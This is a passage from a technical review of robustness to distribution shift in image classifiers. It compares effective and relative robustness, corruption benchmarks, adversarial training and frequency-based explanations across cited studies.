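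### Do corruption scores predict results on real photographs?

Natural test sets are expensive to collect, so it would help if robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness to natural ones. Taori and colleagues measured the correlation between the two across the models that had a robustness intervention or extra training data.

| Effective robustness on | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
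|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Neither kind of synthetic test predicts effective robustness well on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. For ImageNetV2, this is probably partly because almost every model is within two points of the baseline, which leaves little to predict apart from noise. On the two video sets, robustness to corruptions correlates moderately with effective robustness.

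Effective robustness on some individual corruptions correlated better with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 than the average over all corruptions did. For the released brightness files, the correlation was 0.56. But a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.28 on ImageNetV2, so training on the corruption did not produce the benefit that the correlation might suggest.

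### Augmentations that helped on renditions and blurry photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues disputed an earlier version of this conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. Besides creating ImageNet-R, they collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs in 100 ImageNet classes by searching Flickr for class names together with the word "blurry". They compared errors on these photographs with errors on the four simulated blurs in ImageNet-C.

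| ResNet-50 trained with | Validation error (%) | Error on simulated blur (%) | Error on real blurry photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| Stylized images | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |

Every method that helped on simulated blur also helped on real blur, but the gains were smaller. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix cut the error by 20 points on simulated blur and by 7 on real blur. With 1,000 photographs of real blur, chance alone moves a score by about 1.6 points, so the differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

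Higher validation accuracy also explains some of these gains. An ordinarily trained ResNet-152 has 2.2 points less error than the ResNet-50 on the validation set and 4.4 points less on the blurry photographs. If that two-to-one ratio holds for other networks, AugMix's lower validation error accounts for nearly 3 of the 4.3 points it gained. Higher accuracy does not account for the gain from DeepAugment with AugMix, because its validation error is slightly higher than the ordinary network's.

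The team also built two datasets with their own training images, on which augmentation barely helped. One contains Google StreetView photographs of shop fronts, sorted into 20 types of business. A ResNet-50 trained on North American pictures had an error rate of 27.2% on similar pictures and 56.7% on pictures from France. The best augmentation only reduced the error rate on French pictures to 55.4%. Changes of year or camera hardly affected the error rate. The other dataset tests how well models recognize clothes when their size, viewpoint, zoom or visibility changes. Most gains under these shifts came with gains on ordinary pictures.

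Altogether, Hendrycks and colleagues tested four ideas for improving robustness:

- Larger models helped on ImageNet-C, the blurry photographs, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.
- Pre-training on more data helped on the first three of these but barely on ImageNet-R.
- Self-attention, which lets a network relate distant parts of an image, helped on the same three and not on ImageNet-R.
- Varied augmentation helped on all of them except ImageNet-A.

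None of the four clearly improved results on the clothing pictures beyond what ordinary accuracy explains.

This list mixes gains in accuracy with gains in robustness. On ImageNet-R, for example, larger networks improve by about as much as their validation accuracy would predict. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests vision transformers of different sizes on generated images in which a disturbance grows gradually. Larger ones did better, but parameter count no longer explained the improvement once ordinary accuracy was held constant.

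The two teams largely agree on the measurements. When Taori and colleagues added the DeepAugment networks to their study, they found the large effective robustness on ImageNet-R described above and none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Among networks with robustness interventions other than adversarial training, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. Synthetic augmentation can therefore help on natural images, but so far it has helped mainly where texture or fine image detail changes.

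### Why the trend is so regular

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to test how widely the linear trend holds. For ImageNetV2, the fit across 219 models had an r² of 0.996. The fit was similarly tight for several re-collections of CIFAR-10 and for satellite images taken in later years. Simple older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image according to the most similar training images, fell on the same line as neural networks.

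Changing a model's size, training it longer or training it on between 1% and 80% of the images moved it along the baseline but not off it. Hyperparameter tuning and early stopping therefore raise accuracy on the shifted set about as much as the baseline predicts.

Older theory does not explain this regularity, because it only bounds the gap between the two accuracies by some measure of how different the two kinds of images are. Within that bound, models with equal validation accuracy could still differ widely on the shifted set.

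Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical example in which a line does appear. Two classes have their centres on opposite sides of the origin, and every data point is a centre plus random noise. A linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary through the origin. If m is the distance from a class centre to the boundary and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, its accuracy is

acc₁ = Φ(m / σ)

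where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift multiplies the class centres by a factor a, multiplies the noise by a factor g, and moves the centres some way in a random direction. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly parallel to the boundary, so this last change hardly affects the distance m. The new accuracy is then about Φ(a·m / (g·σ)), which gives

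Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (a / g) × Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

The function Φ⁻¹ is the probit, which has a shape very close to the logit's. With a = 0.7 and g = 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy drops to about 82% accuracy, and one with 80% drops to about 72%. Accurate and inaccurate classifiers fall on the same line because a/g depends only on the shift.

The example also shows three ways the trend could break. With adversarial examples, an attacker who knows the classifier can choose the direction of the shift, so it is no longer random. Pre-training data may contain information about the shift. The noise may also change shape, for instance by growing in directions where the original data varied little. Miller and colleagues tested this last case by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. When the noise was equally strong in every direction, the linear fit was poor (r² = 0.44). When the noise varied in the same directions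 as the images, r² rose to 0.93.

### Where the trend weakens or reverses

The trend fails on Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in microscope images of tissue. The test images come from a hospital that is absent from the training data, and hospitals stain and photograph their samples differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one, so a baseline computed from accuracy on the familiar hospitals would not be meaningful here.

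Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that ordinary and shifted accuracy can even move in opposite directions. Suppose, as an invented example, that 95% of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A model that looks only at the background gets 95% on similar photographs, while a model that looks at the animal's shape gets 90%. If the backgrounds are swapped in the test photographs, the first model drops to 5% and the second stays at 90%. Relying more on the background therefore raises a model's ordinary accuracy and lowers its shifted accuracy.

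To look for this pattern in real data, Teney and colleagues took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, more passes meant slightly higher accuracy on familiar hospitals and lower accuracy on the new one. They then trained more versions with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. These covered a wider range of accuracies and made the decline obvious. They also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

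Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because of which models those studies compared. When Teney and colleagues kept only their ordinary models with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the decline disappeared and the points formed a vertical line, with similar ordinary accuracy but widely varying shifted accuracy.

Early stopping on ordinary accuracy may therefore keep the checkpoints that work best under the shift out of the results. The ImageNet evidence mostly suggests otherwise, since the relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on ImageNetV2 is nearly linear across hundreds of models. But nearly all of those models were chosen for their ordinary accuracy, so they are weak evidence about what other training objectives could achieve.

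*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu et al., 2024) shows that incorrect training labels, combined with many irrelevant features, can also make the correlation negative. A model that learns the wrong labels has to rely on features unrelated to the class, and a shift in those features then causes errors. ImageNet has many incorrect labels, but they have evidently not disturbed the trend on ImageNetV2.

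More recent work raises doubts about using the trend outside image classification. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) studied tabular data that included text converted to numbers, and warns that training on uncurated text can lead to spurious predictions of performance under shift. It also notes that accuracy can be a poor measure when some classes are much more common than others and, alongside accuracy, plots a score that weights all classes equally.

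The relationship between accuracy and robustness can also differ between weak and strong models. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 56 ImageNet models on a different task, recognising images that belong to none of the known classes. Up to the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 (76.2%), more accurate models tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). A single correlation over all 56 models would have hidden this change. Most of the models in the lower range had undergone adversarial training, so the positive correlation there may reflect the type of training as much as the accuracy.

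## Adversarial-only training on corrupted images

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool and usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Taori and colleagues found that such networks often did better on video frames than their validation accuracy would predict, but usually worse than the same network with standard training. Studies of corrupted images have reported both gains and losses, mostly because of differences in the dataset, the perturbation radius and the way researchers averaged over the corruptions.

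### The training objective

Vanilla training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial-only training looks for parameters that keep the loss small on the worst nearby version of each image. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, write this goal as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

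minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, x is an image, y its label and L the loss. The perturbation δ must stay within the radius ε, and x + δ must still be a valid image. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a neural network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the same method that attackers use. One training step goes as follows:

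1. Take a batch of training images, for instance 128.
2. Run PGD on each image for a set number of steps, each of which raises the loss while keeping the change within ε.
3. Update θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The clean images play no part in this update.

The next batch faces an attack on the updated network, so the perturbations change as training goes on.

Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with five attack steps takes about six times as long as training without them. The fastest version takes a single step as large as the radius and roughly doubles the computation. At larger radii, this version can fail because the network may learn to resist the one-step attack while a multi-step attack still fools it. Kireev and colleagues used one step for small radii and ten steps for radii of 8/255 and above.

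The radius limits how far an attacker can alter each image during training. At a radius of zero, the procedure is standard training. As the radius grows, the network can no longer rely on features that an attacker could alter within the limit, even if they are useful on ordinary photographs. Rusak and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that classified 60.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.2% for a standard one. Under an attack that could change each colour value by at most a quarter of one level on the 0–255 scale, the standard network's accuracy fell to 18.1% and the adversarially trained network's to 58.5%.

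### Gains on small images, losses on ImageNet

Early results were encouraging. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported better corruption scores on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the dataset, for a variant of adversarial training called adversarial logit pairing. Rusak and colleagues point out that later work found this variant gave no real protection against attacks. Ford and colleagues found that standard adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, from 76.3% to 80.9%. They could not repeat the test on ImageNet because nobody had yet released a robust ImageNet network.

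Rusak and colleagues later obtained two such networks from other research groups and tested them on ImageNet-C. Both scored about ten percentage points lower than vanilla networks of the same type. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities.

| | ResNet-50, vanilla | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, vanilla | ResNet-152, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | 39.2 | 29.1 | 45.0 | 35.0 |
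| Without the three noises | 42.3 | 32.0 | 47.9 | 35.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 | 45.1 | 22.1 |
| Frosted glass | 26.8 | 30.8 | 32.8 | 31.7 |
| Snow | 32.5 | 24.4 | 38.7 | 42.0 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 49.1 | 4.6 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | 42.8 | 9.3 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 | 50.5 | 54.1 |

The adversarially trained ResNet-152 also has an extra denoising layer, so it differs from the vanilla one in more than training. In both pairs, two of the fifteen corruptions, fog and contrast, account for about half of the total loss. Without them, the adversarially trained networks trail by five or six points instead of ten.

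Lower clean accuracy explains some of the rest. Effective and relative robustness can separate the two effects for the ResNet-50. Among vanilla networks, AlexNet gets 56.5% on clean images and 21.1% on ImageNet-C, while a ResNet-50 gets 76.1% and 39.2%. A straight line through these two points on the logit scale predicts about 24% on ImageNet-C for a network with 60.5% clean accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 gets 29.1%, which is about 5 points above that prediction (its effective robustness) and 10 points below the vanilla ResNet-50 (its relative robustness). A baseline from two networks is crude, but the result matches the pattern on video frames. The adversarially trained network handles corruption better than an ordinary network of equal clean accuracy would, but the vanilla ResNet-50 is still the better choice of the two for corrupted images.

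The same pattern holds for another adversarially trained ResNet-50. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, report a clean error of 46.2% and an mCE of 94.0 for it, against 23.9% and 76.7 for a standard ResNet-50. Its clean error is higher than AlexNet's 43.5%, but its mCE is slightly lower than AlexNet's 100.

### Errors in noise and adversarial examples

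Ford and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect adversarial training to help, at least on noise. They argue that adversarial examples and mistakes on noisy images both occur because the boundary between right and wrong answers lies close to the image.

The argument is simplest for a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat. Gaussian noise adds a random amount, with standard deviation σ, to each of the n colour values. A noisy image therefore lies at a distance of about σ√n from the original, in a random direction. When n is large, nearly all random directions run almost parallel to the boundary, so noise carries the image over it only if the boundary is close. If a share μ of the noisy copies gives errors, the distance d to the nearest error is

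d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function from the previous section. Suppose σ is 0.1, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, the noisy copy lies almost 39 away, about 170 times as far. A classifier that handles 99% of very noisy images correctly can still fail after a tiny, well-chosen change.

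The formula assumes a flat boundary, which neural networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues checked it by running PGD against several networks. Most of the errors they found were at roughly the predicted distance. A theorem about Gaussian noise shows that, for a boundary of any shape, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ), with equality when the boundary is flat. A network can therefore become harder to attack around noisy images only if it also makes fewer mistakes on them. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training did make the network tolerate more noise.

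Training on corrupted images can also improve adversarial robustness. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on images with Gaussian noise, and its accuracy under the quarter-step attack rose from 18.1% to 28.1%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C, excluding the noise corruptions, rose from 42.3% to 47.1%.

However, the theory does not guarantee better accuracy on noisy test images, because it covers only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, and adversarial training reduces their number. In Rusak's comparison, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost nine points on Gaussian noise and the ResNet-152 roughly kept its accuracy, so neither showed the gain seen on CIFAR-10. Ford and colleagues also found an exception in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where an adversarially trained network scored 78.2% on images with Gaussian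 noise, compared with 96.9% for a normally trained network. An adversarially trained MNIST network can resist small changes by rounding each pixel to black or white, but this fails under strong noise.

The theory also covers only noise, but the largest losses in accuracy are on fog and contrast. At the highest severity in CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on contrast and from 76.6% to 44.2% on fog.

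### High and low frequencies

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* traces these opposite effects to spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness or colour changes across an image. A gradual change from light to dark across a sky is low frequency, while the speckle in a noisy photograph is high frequency. A Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns, from broad to fine, and gives the strength of each.

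The researchers subtracted each clean CIFAR-10 image from its corrupted copy and measured the frequencies in the difference. Natural images are strongest at low frequencies. Noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency content than a photograph. Many kinds of blur also mainly affect high frequencies, because they remove fine detail. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

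They then added one wave pattern at a time to test images, each at the same overall strength, and recorded the error rate for each. The vanilla network made many mistakes at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much more resistant at high frequencies but somewhat worse than the vanilla one at the lowest. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the vanilla network's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained one.

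Networks use fine detail because it helps them classify. ImageNet networks trained and tested on images without low frequencies reached over 50% accuracy, although a person can barely see anything in such images. Adversarial training disturbs this detail in every training image, so the network learns to ignore it and rely on broad shapes and shading. This improves accuracy when a corruption damages fine detail but lowers it when the corruption damages shading.

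If this explanation is right, removing high frequencies should have a similar effect. The researchers trained a network behind a filter that removes fine detail from every image. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, except in the last row.

| | Vanilla | Adversarially trained | Trained behind the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
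| Frosted glass | 56.8 | 80.2 | 87.7 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | 91.6 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 81.9 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 69.2 |
| Average over 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 81.0 | 83.0 |
| mCE (lower is better) | 100 | 108 | 89 |

The filter produced the same pattern of gains and losses without any adversarial examples. This is good evidence that at least part of what adversarial training does is reduce a classifier's use of fine detail.

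The account is much weaker at predicting what will help with low-frequency corruptions. The researchers created random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency and trained a network on images with this "fog noise". The network became more resistant to low-frequency wave patterns, but its accuracy on fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe. The researchers suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because natural images carry most of their information in the low frequencies.

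Saikia and colleagues found that training on one low-frequency change, altered contrast, does help. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 that had been trained with AugMix on 100 ImageNet classes, errors fell on fog, frost and brightness, and the clean error stayed at 11.8%. Fog lowers a picture's contrast but random noise with the same frequencies does not, which may be why training on altered contrast helped when training on fog noise did not. Predicting which training will help apparently requires knowing what a corruption does to the picture as well as how much it changes each frequency.

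Frequency does not explain everything on ImageNet either. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* tested adversarial training only on CIFAR-10. Rusak's ImageNet results fit the frequency account on fog, contrast and pixelation, but not on defocus blur, where accuracy dropped by 17 and 23 points even though the blur removes fine detail.

### Choosing the radius for corruptions

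The networks that Rusak and colleagues tested came from groups trying to defend against attacks, and a good defence needs a fairly large radius. Kireev and colleagues argue that earlier studies of corruptions simply used such public networks without adjusting the radius. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of radii and tested them on CIFAR-10-C:

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (%) |
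|---|---|
| Vanilla | 74.5 |
| Adversarial-only, radius 1/255 | 82.7 |
| Adversarial-only, radius 8/255 (the usual choice) | 73.8 |

At a radius of 8/255, the network loses so much clean accuracy that it ends up slightly worse than the vanilla network on corrupted images. At 1/255, clean accuracy drops only from 95.1% to 93.3%, and the network gains eight points under corruption. Separate batch normalization is not needed for this gain, since AdvProp, which uses it, scored 82.9%, almost the same as adversarial-only training.

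Surprisingly, even such small perturbations help. Kireev and colleagues found that a radius of 0.1 worked best when they limited the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. By the same measure, the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C change an image by 0.4 to 13, which is 4 to 130 times as much.

The best radius depends on the corruption. It was 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise. On fog and contrast, adversarial training did worse than vanilla training even at the smallest radius. Choosing a better radius removes the average loss on CIFAR-10-C, but not the losses on fog and contrast.

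The gain almost disappears on larger images. Kireev and colleagues repeated the search on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, because searching on the full dataset would have taken too much computation. Vanilla training reached 47.5% accuracy on the corrupted images. Adversarial training reached 47.7% with the best pixel-wise radius and 48.4% with the best limit on the perturbation's overall length. Clean accuracy was almost unchanged, at 86.6% for vanilla training and 86.3% for the best adversarial-only network.

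A gain of 0.9 points is hard to tell apart from noise. The test covers only 5,000 different photographs, and the researchers chose the radius using accuracy on the same 15 corruptions, although choosing it on the hold-out corruptions gave the same results. On CIFAR-10, three training runs of a related method differed by about 0.2 points, but the paper gives no such figure for ImageNet-100.

Other methods helped far more on the same 100 classes. AugMix alone reached 52.3%. Kireev's variant of adversarial training, which perturbs the outputs of several layers as well as the image, reached 48.8% alone and 54.8% combined with AugMix. For ImageNet-sized images, small adversarial perturbations therefore look more useful when added to varied augmentation than when used in place of it.

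### What the average over 15 corruptions hides

Adversarial training greatly improves accuracy on some corruptions and greatly reduces it on others, so the average depends on which corruptions are in the set and how the metric weights them. On CIFAR-10-C, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* reports that adversarial training raised a network's average accuracy from 77% to 81% but worsened its mCE from 100 to 108 on the same images.

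The two metrics disagree because this version of mCE divides each error by the vanilla network's error. The vanilla network gets 10.0% of foggy images wrong and the adversarially trained one 27.4%, a ratio of 2.7. On frosted glass, the error falls from 43.2% to 19.8%, a ratio of 0.46. Adversarial training therefore gains more accuracy on frosted glass (23 points) than it loses on fog (17 points), but fog raises mCE more than frosted glass lowers it, because the fog ratio is 1.7 above 1 and the frosted glass ratio is 0.54 below 1.

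Rusak and colleagues used ImageNet-C to test an AlexNet trained against universal perturbations, which are single perturbations that fool the network on almost any image. Its average accuracy was 22.2%, compared with 21.1% for a standard AlexNet. Accuracy rose from 11.4% to 20.1% on Gaussian noise but fell from 18.1% to 4.3% on fog and from 14.7% to 4.8% on contrast.

ImageNet-C's mix of corruptions also favours some methods. It has three kinds of noise and four of blur, but only a few corruptions that mainly affect low frequencies. If it had one kind of noise and three of fog, the same adversarially trained networks would score much worse on average.

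Saikia and colleagues used the opposite effects by training two networks, one specialised in high-frequency corruptions and one in low-frequency ones, and averaging their predictions. Both networks started from training with DeepAugment and AugMix. On the full ImageNet, the pair had an mCE of 47.9 and a clean error of 22.7%, compared with 51.9 and 24.0% for a pair of networks both trained the same way. Neither specialist used adversarial training, but the result suggests that making a single network more resistant to corruptions at one end of the frequency range increases its errors at the other.

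### Larger networks

All of these measurements come from convolutional networks in studies published between 2019 and 2021, and the largest network is a ResNet-152. They do not show how the large adversarially trained models of 2025 and 2026 handle fog and contrast.

A larger network trained on more images can probably fit adversarial examples while losing less clean accuracy, which would raise its score on most corruptions. The losses on low-frequency corruptions such as fog and contrast are less likely to disappear, since small networks have them even at the smallest radius that Kireev and colleagues tried. More varied training data could still reduce these losses if it contains many foggy or low-contrast pictures.

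Higher average accuracy on ImageNet-C would not show that adversarial training improves robustness to corruptions, because better clean accuracy alone could raise the average. A proper test would report accuracy on each corruption separately and compare the adversarially trained model with a vanilla model of the same architecture, trained on the same images.

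## Adversarial-only training on photographs, renditions and video

The effect of adversarial-only training on unaltered images depends on the kind of image. On ordinary photographs, adversarially trained networks score about as well as vanilla networks with the same validation accuracy, which puts them well below the vanilla version of the same architecture. On paintings, toys and drawings, they often beat the vanilla version. On neighbouring video frames, their predictions are steadier than their accuracy would suggest, but they usually still score lower than the vanilla version.

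### Neighbouring video frames

Two successive frames of a film can look identical to a person and still get different labels from a classifier. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust test for this. Each test consists of groups of frames around a central frame, the anchor. Human experts checked that the object stays in view, belongs to the labelled class and is not very blurry. A network gets two scores:

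anchor accuracy = (anchor frames classified correctly) / (all anchor frames)

worst-frame accuracy = (groups with every frame classified correctly) / (all groups)

A group contains the anchor and up to 20 neighbours that people marked as similar to it. Suppose a network gets 750 of 1,000 anchors right but misclassifies at least one neighbour in 190 of those 750 groups. Its anchor accuracy is 75% and its worst-frame accuracy is 56%. The test resembles an adversarial attack in which the attacker can choose only among real frames.

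Taori and colleagues used anchor accuracy as the standard score and worst-frame accuracy as the shifted score. Effective robustness (ρ) therefore measures how consistently a network classifies the frames compared with vanilla networks that have the same anchor accuracy. Relative robustness (τ) compares the network's worst-frame accuracy with that of the vanilla base model.

| Average over adversarially trained networks, in points | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
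|---|---|---|
| ρ, all architectures | +6.7 | +4.9 |
| ρ, ResNet-50 only | +4.3 | +3.9 |
| τ, ResNet-50 only | −8.5 | −0.7 |

Combining the two ResNet-50 rows gives τ − ρ, which is the loss we would expect from lower anchor accuracy alone if the vanilla ResNet-50 lies on the baseline. This loss is 12.8 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.6 on YTBB-Robust. Adversarial training recovered about a third of it on the first test and most of it on the second, where a few networks were more accurate than the vanilla one.

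Resistance to attacks and steadiness across frames seem to be related. Across the models with a robustness intervention or extra training data, effective robustness to PGD attacks correlated with effective robustness on the worst frames at 0.84 for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.70 for YTBB-Robust. On the anchor frames, the correlations were only 0.3 to 0.4. Most of this pattern comes from the adversarially trained networks.

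An earlier study of YouTube videos had reported a correlation of about 0.95 between steadiness across frames and accuracy under colour changes. Taori and colleagues attribute much of this correlation to ordinary accuracy, which raises both scores and was not controlled for in the earlier study. In their tests, a network trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point under that corruption, while a vanilla network lost 12. On video, the first network lost 18 points between the anchor frame and the worst frame, and the vanilla network lost 19.

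Training with random Gaussian noise can do better than adversarial training on the anchor frames alone, which count as photographs from a different source. On YTBB-Robust, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a ρ of 6.4, but most adversarially trained networks did not have a positive τ. A ResNet-50 trained on images with Gaussian noise had a smaller ρ of 3.6 but a τ of 4.0. The noise lowered its validation accuracy by about 3 points, while adversarial training at a radius of 4/255 lowered accuracy by nearly 14.

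### Renditions and sketches

Adversarial training helps most clearly on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues found a ρ of 22.7 points and a τ of 5.7 points for a network that combines adversarial training with feature denoising, which adds layers that smooth the network's feature maps. No model trained without extra data had a higher ρ. DeepAugment with AugMix on a ResNet-50 has a ρ about half as large but a τ of almost 11 points, so it improves its base model's accuracy on renditions more. Adversarial training has the larger ρ partly because it lowers validation accuracy, which lowers the ImageNet-R accuracy that the baseline predicts.

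*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) includes ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same networks, which we need to see whether the gain extends to other architectures. Its benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers 55 ImageNet models, both convolutional networks and transformers. Some were trained normally, some were pre-trained on the full ImageNet or on unlabelled images, and some were trained adversarially. The researchers tested all of them on the validation set, ImageNetV2, the relabelled validation set and seven shifted sets. Their own adversarial training used three attack steps and a radius of 4/255.

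ARES-Bench reports accuracies, so τ can be computed by subtraction. A logit line fitted to the study's 13 vanilla convolutional networks can serve as the baseline for ρ. The table gives ρ, rounded to whole points because this baseline is rough, and then τ. ConvNeXt-L is a large convolutional network from 2022 that borrows design ideas from transformers.

| ρ and τ, in points | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ConvNeXt-L |
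|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy, vanilla and adversarial (%) | 75.9, 66.1 | 78.2, 72.4 | 84.3, 78.1 |
| ImageNet-R | +18, +4.9 | +17, +6.7 | +20, +5.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +9, −1.2 | +11, +2.0 | +18, +5.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0, −10.3 | 0, −6.9 | 0, −8.0 |
| ObjectNet | −1, −8.8 | −1, −7.0 | −1, −9.4 |

On ImageNet-R, all three adversarially trained networks beat their normally trained versions, even though they are 6 to 10 points worse on the validation set. The gain on sketches grows with the size of the network. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the networks' accuracy is almost exactly what their validation accuracy would predict.

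The size of τ also depends on how good the vanilla network is. A Wide-ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with more channels per layer, has a ρ of about +15 on ImageNet-R but a τ of −2.2. Its vanilla version was unusually strong, with 81.5% on the validation set. ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, has a ρ of about +19 and a τ of +17.9. Its vanilla version was weak for its size, with 75.8% on the validation set and 32.8% on ImageNet-R. With ordinary pre-training on the full ImageNet, ViT-B got 56.8% on ImageNet-R, which makes it a better choice for labelling cartoons than the adversarially trained version, which got 50.7%. The pre-trained network is only about 3 points above the baseline, so nearly all of its advantage comes from being a better classifier in general.

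### Re-collected photographs, household scenes and ImageNet-A

The results of Taori and colleagues on ImageNetV2 agree with the table. The ρ values below compare adversarially trained networks with a vanilla ResNet-50.

| Network | Validation accuracy (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, vanilla | 76.1 | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50, radius 4/255 | 62.4 | +0.53 |
| ResNet-50, radius 8/255 | 47.9 | +1.35 |
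| ResNet-152 with feature denoising | 65.3 | +0.38 |
| ResNeXt-101 with feature denoising | 68.3 | −0.11 |

Ordinary ResNet-50s from different sources differ by about a point on this measure, so only the network with radius 8/255 stands out at all, and it has lost 28 points of validation accuracy. Its τ is roughly −25. The network with radius 4/255 has a τ of about −13, based on what appears to be the same network in ARES-Bench.

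On ObjectNet, the ρ values of about −1 from ARES-Bench are consistent with the weak negative correlation with robustness to attacks that Taori and colleagues found. ARES-Bench scores are lower than those in the original ObjectNet paper (20% instead of 29% for a vanilla ResNet-152), probably because the two teams prepared or scored the images differently. Comparisons within ARES-Bench are still fair.

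ImageNet-A needs a different comparison, since its trend bends at the accuracy of a ResNet-50. A simple substitute for the baseline is a vanilla network with nearly the same validation accuracy:

- The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L gets 14.1% on ImageNet-A. A vanilla ResNet-152 of equal validation accuracy gets 6.4%, which gives a ρ of about +8. The vanilla ConvNeXt-L gets 41.3%, so τ is −27.2. Some of the 8 points may come from ConvNeXt's design and not from adversarial training.
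- The adversarially trained ResNet-50 gets 2.6%. VGG-13, the vanilla network closest to it in validation accuracy, gets 2.2%, so ρ is close to zero. Here τ is +2.5, but only because the vanilla ResNet-50 gets 0.1% on a set built from its own mistakes.

The 27-point loss is so large because ImageNet-A exaggerates differences between networks that are better than a ResNet-50. Adversarial training lowered ConvNeXt-L's validation accuracy by about 6 points, which is enough to remove most of its lead on ImageNet-A.

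Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion about transformers in *Robust ART*, which compared 49 standard architectures under matched training settings. They report that adversarial training made transformers and MLP-Mixers (networks that use neither convolution nor attention) more robust to every kind of noise they tested, and their tests included ImageNet-A. In ARES-Bench, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ViT-B on ImageNet-A from 11.4% to 8.9%, and that of the smaller ViT-S from 8.8% to 6.1%. The two studies trained their networks differently, and matched settings can keep a transformer trained without adversarial examples below its best, which makes any intervention look better.

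Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial and natural robustness trade off against each other within an architecture, and that the features learned in adversarial training generalise poorly to real-world shifts. The measured accuracy losses support the trade-off, but the conclusion about features is too broad. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the adversarially trained networks do about as well as vanilla networks with the same validation accuracy, so their losses there mostly reflect their lower validation accuracy. On renditions, their features generalise better than those of vanilla networks.

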